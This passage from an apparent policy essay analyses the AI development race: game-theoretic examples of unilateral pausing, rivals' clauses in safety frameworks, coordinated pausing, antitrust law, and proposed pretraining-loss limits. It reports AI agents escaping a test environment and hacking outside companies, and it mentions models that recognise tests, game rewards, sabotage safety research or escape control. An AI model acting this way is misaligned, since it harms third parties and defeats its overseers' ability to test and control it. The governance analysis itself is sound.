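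These examples show that companies found the race story useful. They are weaker evidence that it changed what governments did, and weaker still that it made China speed up. The US government published its AI plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, during a conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. If others had the same experience, the American forecast that China would race was weakening the people most likely to prevent that.

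Misreading a rival can also start a race, even when no one exaggerates. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that a precaution by one side may look like aggression to the other. For example, a government might buy chips in case its rival races, and the rival might take the purchase as proof that the race has begun. A 2026 anthology from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School also challenges the idea that AI is a contest with only one winner, and warns that this framing hides the political and economic conditions that shape the technology.

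People who publish alarming forecasts reply that nobody will slow down for a danger they haven't heard of. Lifland told AXRP that a concrete story makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument, and that many people now entering AI safety because of *AI 2027* probably have a clearer idea of what could go wrong. The models partly support this. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, racing stops being an equilibrium once the risk is high enough. If developers underestimate a risk of that size, an accurate warning could lead them to pace.

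Events in 2026 are consistent with this view. After several companies published warnings, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies and some of the companies' leaders called for a way to slow development together. But Axios also attributes the change of mood to AI systems' behavior, including a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked two outside companies. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Forecasts may have prepared people to interpret the incident, but nobody can tell from this sequence whether people would have called for a slowdown without the forecasts.

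Critics and defenders disagree less than they appear to, because they are mostly talking about different forecasts. The critics' best evidence concerns predictions of what a rival will do, such as the claim that China is racing to AGI. These predictions make slowing down look more dangerous. The defenders' best evidence concerns predictions of what the technology will do to everyone, which make racing look more dangerous. However, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* each contain both kinds of prediction.

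A forecaster can at least separate what rivals could do from what they seem to be planning, and give the evidence for each. Many readers of the 1958 missile estimates failed to make this distinction. A forecast that China could build AGI by a certain date if it devoted most of its computing power to the task can be correct even if China has no plan to do so. An American official who reads only the date may start a programme to beat it, which would give China a reason to start its own.

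## The argument that a rival would build it anyway

Developers who accept that a race is dangerous often defend taking part in it by arguing that powerful AI will arrive with or without them. The argument has four steps:

1. Several companies and governments can build powerful AI and intend to do so.
2. If one developer stopped, the others would carry on much as before, so powerful AI would arrive at about the same time.
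3. How dangerous it is depends on how carefully the leading developers work.
4. A careful developer therefore lowers the risk by being one of the leaders, and would raise it by leaving the lead to others.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The company argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

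The second step takes rivals' behaviour as fixed. That is reasonable for a small company, but a frontier developer's rivals may react to what it does. They may also be using the same argument. If three leading developers each continue because the other two will, none of them could prevent powerful AI by stopping alone, but whether it arrives still depends on what all three decide.

### Three developers and one milestone

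Suppose developer A will reach some dangerous milestone, such as fully automated AI research, in month 12. B and C will reach it in month 14, and the next developer, D, in month 30. For now, assume that nobody's progress depends on anyone else's.

| Who stops | First to reach the milestone | Month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 12 | None |
| A | B and C | 14 | 2 months |
| B, C or both | A | 12 | None |
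| A and B | C | 14 | 2 months |
| A and C | B | 14 | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D | 30 | 18 months |

A can truthfully say that it brings the milestone forward by only two months, and B and C can each say that they make no difference. These separate effects add up to two months, but the three developers together bring the milestone forward by 18 months.

The effect of stopping also depends on what the others do. A's decision makes a difference of 18 months if B and C have already stopped, and B's makes a difference of 16 months if A and C have. So when A calls its own effect small, it is also predicting that B or C will continue. As in the two-developer game, announcing that prediction can help make it true, because it gives the other developers another reason to continue.

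One way to divide the 18 months is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages the delay each of the three adds by stopping, across every order in which they could stop. This assigns about 7.3 months to A and 5.3 each to B and C. These figures divide responsibility, but the delay A could achieve by stopping alone is still two months.

The argument can even be right for each developer when it is wrong for all of them together. Suppose that every month of delay lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, because safety researchers have longer to work. A's careful practices lower it by 1 point, and B's and C's by 0.5 points each. If the other two take part anyway, A removes only two months by joining, which raises the risk by 0.4 points, and B or C removes none. Each of them therefore lowers the risk on balance by taking part. But all three together lower the risk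 by 2 points through their practices and raise it by 3.6 points by removing 18 months.

That calculation assumes D would be an ordinary developer without the others' special precautions. If D were so reckless that its lead added more than another 1.6 points of risk, the three would do better to take part. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he objects to stopping on the grounds that an authoritarian state must not build powerful AI first. It is a better argument than the claim that somebody will build it anyway, because it depends on who D is and how D would behave, which people can investigate.

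### When rivals use the leader's ideas

Now suppose B relies on ideas that A publishes, and would need until month 20 without them. If A stopped, C would still reach the milestone in month 14, so A's effect would still be two months. If C relied on A's ideas too, B and C would both reach it in month 20, and A's effect would be eight months.

A could also keep building but stop publishing. It would still reach the milestone in month 12, but its lead would grow from two months to eight, and it could spend the extra time on safety before anyone overtook it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment, saying the details might help competitors speed up. But secrecy may also withhold some information that rivals and outside researchers need to make AI safe, and it can't stop rivals from using ideas that are already public.

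A's departure might instead help its rivals. If A's researchers and customers moved to B, and B then arrived in month 13, A would have gained only one month by stopping. The 18-month figure is also uncertain. D might arrive well before month 30 if it hired the researchers and bought the chips that the other three no longer wanted, or later if it depended on the other three's ideas.

To make its claim honestly, A must therefore estimate when B and C would arrive if A did not exist. The published figures on Anthropic's and OpenAI's progress don't provide that estimate.

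### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy relies on changing what its rivals do. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic shares safety techniques, sets an example, and publishes risk analyses, which he expects to help the public and governments oversee the industry.

His main example is hiring, where recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because companies respond to market pressure without coordination.

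The second step of the argument that a rival would build it anyway requires rivals' behaviour to be nearly fixed, but the race to the top requires it to be changeable. These can both hold if rivals copy practices that do little harm to their business and refuse those that do a lot. A company that publishes its safety tests to please recruits loses little, whereas one that delays a model by six months may lose its best customers.

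The history of safety frameworks, in which companies name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires, fits that explanation fairly well. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, although the British government had also been asking companies for such policies. GovAI, an AI governance research group, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks spread quickly, but promising to pause was much more demanding, and Anthropic itself gave up that promise in February 2026.

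Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is a drawback of the strategy. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws other companies into both. Whether this is a good trade depends on how safe the best practices are. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, competitors who match them will have moved faster toward superintelligence and still not be safe. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but thinks the example would be less powerful.

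Mowshowitz also sees a weakness in the hiring mechanism, though he likes it overall. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think the company wants to hear about. A rival would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. That could still lead to better behaviour, but it would make Amodei's anecdotes weaker evidence of what candidates care about.

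The best reply to Mowshowitz is that without Anthropic, the race to superintelligence would be nearly as fast, because Google and OpenAI would still be racing each other, but there might be hardly any competition to adopt better practices. Unlike a company far behind, a company near the front can also test safety methods on the most capable models and show that a careful developer can succeed commercially.

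This reply justifies being close to the front more than being in the lead. In the worked example, the world loses two months because A takes part, but loses no time because B does. A careful developer in B's position would have models almost as capable to study, and could recruit, publish and lobby much as A does. But if A hurried because B was two months behind, B would be speeding up the field as well. So neither side can settle the dispute without knowing how strongly developers react to a close competitor compared with one a year behind.

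### What one company achieves by pausing

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that one company pausing alone would mainly change who leads and would not produce the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone might be less safe. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

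The worked example supports this argument if B and C ignore A's pause. One of them takes the lead, and the world gains two months. But a pause also gives rivals information, because a company that gives up revenue over something it found in its own model is more believable than one that publishes a warning and keeps building. Rivals might then take the danger more seriously and governments might act, but rivals might also see a chance to win.

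In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude and chose on its own not to release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. This is a poor test of whether restraint can spread, because Anthropic had not announced its decision, so its rivals had no example to follow. Anthropic is probably right that a quiet pause would mainly change who leads, but it has much less basis for saying the same of a public pause accompanied by evidence of danger.

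### Clauses about competitors

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all address the problem of careless rivals. OpenAI does so in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind does so in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

| Company | What it may do if a rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | Main limits |
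|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower the safeguards it requires for the capability in question | It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Continue without meeting the standards it recommends for the whole industry | It expects to carry out its own safety plans regardless, but some of these are public goals, not hard commitments |
| Google DeepMind | Count the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to consider its own release low-risk | It must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |

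OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. The clause allows the company to lower its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and share information to show that it is still more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

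A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The requirement to announce a change applies to lowered standards, so OpenAI could presumably give some weight to rivals' models in an ordinary release decision without announcing it.

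In May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training a model if the company did not yet have the security that the model's capabilities required. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that the extra risk from Anthropic's models "would be small" in that case. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

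The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It promises to delay in two situations:

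- It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

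A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and looks likely to speed it up further.

In 2025, restraint was the default, and a reckless rival could justify an exception. The rewritten policy reverses this, and its binding promises to delay apply only when rivals are far behind or careful. In the worked example, neither promise would bind A if B or C were careless, since competitors two months behind are about to build the same thing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so in other cases, but it has not committed to pausing in those cases.

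How much this changed depends on what the old promise meant. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong debated whether such commitments had ever required a company to stop while others continued. One pointed to a passage in which developers say they will delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as applying only when other groups were delaying too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, recommends that Anthropic reverse part of the rewrite and concludes that the industry's frameworks in general "have weak teeth".

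Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) said its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. The company might lower them if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) added a comparison of safeguards. The company reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few protections. It may also accept a level of security that matches what others apply to similar models. Version 3.1 keeps both provisions. Before Version 3.0, the framework made an exception for models similar to ones that had apparently done no harm. Now a rival's poor protection can itself count in favour of a release, although Google also considers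 past incidents and how well its own safeguards work.

Google has also changed what it says about pausing. The 2025 passage on responding to a dangerous model mentioned pausing deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were ready. The equivalent passages in the two later versions leave this out, though Google must still judge the risk acceptable before a wide release.

### How one careless company can lower everyone's standards

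Suppose five companies rate their safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100. Four are at 80, and the fifth releases an equally capable model at 30. If the other four follow a rule like OpenAI's, they may lower their safeguards to any level above 30 that doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If their rule instead lets them match the fifth company, they may drop to 30, and then to 20 if the fifth company later does. Fear of losing customers to a competitor with fewer restrictions is enough to make the four do this, even if none of them wants weak safeguards.

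OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each company assesses only its own change. Suppose the fifth company's release has raised the yearly chance of a serious attack to 10 percent, and each of the other four would add half a percentage point by relaxing. Each could call its addition small, as A, B and C did with their delays, and the same addition would look even smaller if the existing risk were higher. Together, the four additions would raise the chance to 12 percent.

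The lower standard may also be hard to reverse. Once the other four companies have relaxed their safeguards, the fifth achieves little by improving its own, because an attacker can use the other models. It could use the same marginal-risk reasoning to justify leaving its safeguards as they are. The industry could therefore be stable with either high standards everywhere or low standards everywhere, and a single careless release could be enough to move it from high to low.

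Anthropic's second promise depends on the least careful company in a different way, because it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If each competitor independently had a 90 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all of them were careful would be 81 percent with two competitors and 59 percent with five. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they are careful, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. A careful but secretive competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, just as a careless one would.

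The companies have a reasonable defence. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is worth little if the company would break it under pressure, and with a stated exception, governments at least know what to expect. OpenAI's policy also provides real protection by requiring the company to announce any change and keep its standards above the rival's.

The defence is strongest for misuse of publicly available models. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's model, one company's refusal prevents little harm. It is much weaker for dangers that arise inside the company. If A's model might sabotage safety research or escape human control, A lowers the risk by guarding against it, however careless B is. B's model might still cause a disaster, but a second dangerous model would add to the risk.

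Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration when deploying a model that people could misuse, but not when deploying one that could automate AI research. For both kinds of model, however, Google may accept security that only matches what others have. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, makes its promises to delay depend on what competitors do, even though those promises cover the automation of AI research, where Anthropic's own precautions should matter most.

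## Shared limits on the pace of development

Companies can also reverse a rule that lets each one relax when a rival does, by each promising to slow down if the others do. In the example of developers A, B and C, no company could delay fully automated AI research by more than two months alone, but all three together could delay it by 18 months.

Without an agreement, each developer has to forecast how fast the others will go and plan accordingly. An agreement lets the developers choose the pace together, but they still have to forecast whether everyone will comply and how soon they will meet the agreement's conditions for moving on.

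### What an agreement needs

In its June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic listed what a shared pause would require. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if systems for doing this existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nobody has built those systems yet, so this is a conditional expectation and not a commitment that anyone can invoke today.

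An older scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows how the parts could fit together:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
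5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that everyone knows in advance.

The idea had support among specialists well before 2026. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AGI developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how dangerous a capability must be. That is the hardest part to settle, since a developer under commercial pressure will tend to think its own model falls just short of the threshold.

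How reliable the checks must be depends on why the developers race. In the two-developer game where both do best by slowing down, each gets 4 if both keep the agreement, and a developer that secretly races gets only 3, so neither wants to cheat. The checks only have to show each developer that the chance of its rival racing is below one third.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a slow rival is worth 5, so the checks also have to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the rival to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, and keeping the agreement is worth 4. Keeping the agreement is the better choice only if *d* is above one third. If racing against a slow rival were worth 10 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch more than three quarters of cheats.

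Anthropic thinks companies would be strongly tempted to continue while others pause, because doing so could let them take the lead. It also points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the chips and electricity involved have many ordinary uses. Its example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. But regimes like that one took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that much time.

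The choice of adjudicator matters because the evidence will often be ambiguous. A large computing job might be a forbidden training run or a permitted service for customers. If the developers judged each other, one that wanted to resume development could call any doubtful case a breach. If the conditions for resuming are too easy to meet, the pause gives safety researchers little time, but if nobody can meet them, the developers have a reason to leave the agreement.

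### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

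The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count from the first evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Going by staff numbers on LinkedIn, that was about 10, 3 and 2 percent of their employees. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

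Mowshowitz credits this breadth to the wording, because people who disagree about when to slow down, or whether it will ever be necessary, could all sign a request to prepare. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording hid how grave the danger was. He objected, for instance, that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to AI replacing humanity.

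A bolder letter in 2023 achieved less. In it, the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow. The 2026 signers asked for tools that might provide that confidence, but they didn't specify what would trigger a pause, who would adjudicate, or under what conditions development could resume.

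Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He argued that companies could keep training models but should take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

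Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behaviour, so he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The example of A, B and C assumed that every month of delay reduces risk by the same 0.2 percentage points. If Amodei is right, a month of delay reduces risk by much more now than it would have in 2023, and the size of the reduction depends on whether researchers use the time well.

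His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team from outside, such as METR, continuing access like that of its own employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
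- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. They matter for the other steps because a limit on pace requires someone who can check whether a company is keeping to it. An evaluator working inside the company could notice a concealed training run that satellite images or electricity bills would not reveal.

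OpenAI was moving in a similar direction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The company had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident and had deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, a research prototype. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement among rivals but adds that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

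In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The other two principles are pacing the frontier as a whole and setting speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law would bind companies that didn't want to join and give courts or regulators the final say. It could not bind developers in China, which is why his plan still includes the international step. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken its first voluntary steps towards the framework and hoped to formalise them.

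| Measure | State of affairs in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At work, by the company's own choice |
| Similar steps at other companies | Recommended in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies accepted |
| Pause of some frontier work at OpenAI | Carried out by OpenAI alone |
| Common limits among companies in democracies | Proposed |
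| Coordination with China | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents; limits are only proposed |
| US law on the five principles | Early outline |
| System for verifying a pause across companies | Requested by staff; not built |

Everything that companies have done so far, they could do alone. The parts that would let them choose a pace together are still proposals.

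### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to hold back products may be violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law that forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A coordinated pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because rival companies would be promising each other to hold back new models.

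The legal risk of a pausing scheme depends on its design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact carries the greatest risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

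According to game theory, commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence to prove that the companies had made an agreement.

A safety justification might not protect developers who agree to limit their pace, even if a court agreed to hear it. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead allows that a court might treat frontier AI differently, since its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits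 by state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government can't stop.

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue new guidance on when courts and agencies should weigh a pause on its merits. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be a cleaner remedy, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could become cover for ordinary collusion.

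### Who would gain from a limit

A shared limit could benefit the companies whether or not it made anyone safer. Training new models is expensive. If the leading developers all agreed to train less, they could go on selling their existing models and keep more of the revenue. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

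Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more generous about Amodei's motives. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since the government would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. That is a fair warning but weak evidence of bad faith, because a company that sincerely believed in a practice would also adopt it first and then ask for a law.

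The form of the limit may be more revealing. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 90. If both may improve by only 10 points a year, Anthropic keeps its lead for as long as the limit lasts. If instead neither may go above 110 until it meets a safety condition, then at the same pace Anthropic reaches 110 in one year and the rival in two, and the lead disappears. Amodei writes that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which fits the first kind of limit better. Critics who suspect self-interest could reasonably ask Anthropic whether it would accept the second.

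Karpf also makes a more practical criticism of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and those that don't cooperate face heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much will have to be paid by the industry's own funders. He thinks the evaluators would end up less like bank supervisors than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill to be a real check.

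METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic supports part of this, since the company decided what evidence the public could see. But METR still estimated a faster acceleration than Anthropic had published, so evaluators who depend on a company's permission can evidently publish an unwelcome conclusion. They can't make the company release the evidence for it, though, and under a shared limit, rivals would want to see that evidence before slowing down.

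### A limit on pretraining loss

A limit on the pace of development also requires a measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss or, equivalently, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Pachocki regards modern AI as mostly a way to harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict, and therefore compress, a very large body of data. In his view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Measuring prediction also captures progress from research done by AI, which a count of researchers, for example, would miss.

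Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, judging that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify revealing the figures to competitors. Developers can't agree to limit a quantity that they all keep secret, so one of them has to disclose it first. Altman called the release the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well by then, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached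 a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

If the figures use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means that the model typically assigns a probability of about 50 percent to the correct next piece of code. For o3, with a loss of 0.902, it is about 41 percent. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. If it was still near 0.90 then, it would reach 0.70 in about 15 months, around the middle of 2027. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same drop would have taken nine years.

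Unlike the staff statement, this proposal outlines a trigger and a condition for resuming, but it doesn't say who would decide whether either had been met. According to Davidmanheim, several OpenAI employees quickly explained that the company was not making a specific proposal. As Kaplan describes the idea, each developer could adopt the limits individually, which might lower the antitrust risk. But a court might still infer an agreement if all of them announced the same number after discussing it.

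Davidmanheim's own objection is that the companies measure loss in different units. Loss is an average over tokens, and Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. A company that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens gets an average loss of 0.92, while one that divides it into 1,800 gets 0.67 and appears to have passed through Pachocki's whole window. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also have to use the same test text, because each company now measures its loss on its own code.

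### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. The companies use different test texts, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets out the drawbacks and his numbers.

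The most basic drawback of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
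| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has a capability score of 137, and allowed o3, which is more capable. Pachocki could reply that he also asked for limits based on other measurements, and that a lower loss may make later reinforcement learning more productive, but neither reply shows that loss is a sufficient measure by itself.

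Kaplan also objects that developers can manipulate the measured loss, because it depends on how they organise training and on the format of the test. A developer might, for instance, hold back some code from pretraining and teach it to the model later, which would raise the measured loss without making the finished model much worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, although he agrees that a company set on cheating could do it trivially.

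The remaining objection needs no cheating at all. A developer that obeys a limit on pretraining still wants a better model, so it will put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Lorica also notes. An invented formula shows how much this can weaken a limit. Suppose a developer divides a budget of 100 between pretraining (*p*) and reinforcement learning (*r*), and its model's capability is

10√*p* + 10√*r*

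Capability is highest, at 141, when the developer puts 50 into pretraining and 50 into reinforcement learning. Suppose a limit holds pretraining to 20. If the developer left reinforcement learning at 50, capability would fall by 18 percent, to 115. But it can move the remaining 30 to reinforcement learning, raising that share from half of the budget to four fifths. Capability is then 134, only 5 percent below where it started.

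Kaplan thinks this shift could make AI more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting a high score without doing the task, and models that learn to cheat can become misaligned more broadly. A limit on loss might therefore produce models that are slightly less capable but more misaligned. The problem resembles that of forecasters whose actions change the data they rely on. The known relation between loss and capability comes from models trained without such a limit, and it may not hold under one.

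A pretraining limit also leaves research free to continue. Stein-Perlman warns that developers would keep accumulating better methods and could use them all at once when the limit ended. If methods kept improving for a year at OpenAI's recent rate, the loss could drop by 0.156, about seven years of progress at the earlier rate, as soon as the developer trained a new model. Smaller successive limits, like those Pachocki suggests, would break up the jump. Stein-Perlman would prefer to restrict the research itself, through caps on computing power or, failing that, required delays before deployment. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for every kind of limit in this section.

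### Limits on several measures

Kaplan proposes combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, instead of relying on loss alone. Anthropic intends to share data on all three with OpenAI and other developers.

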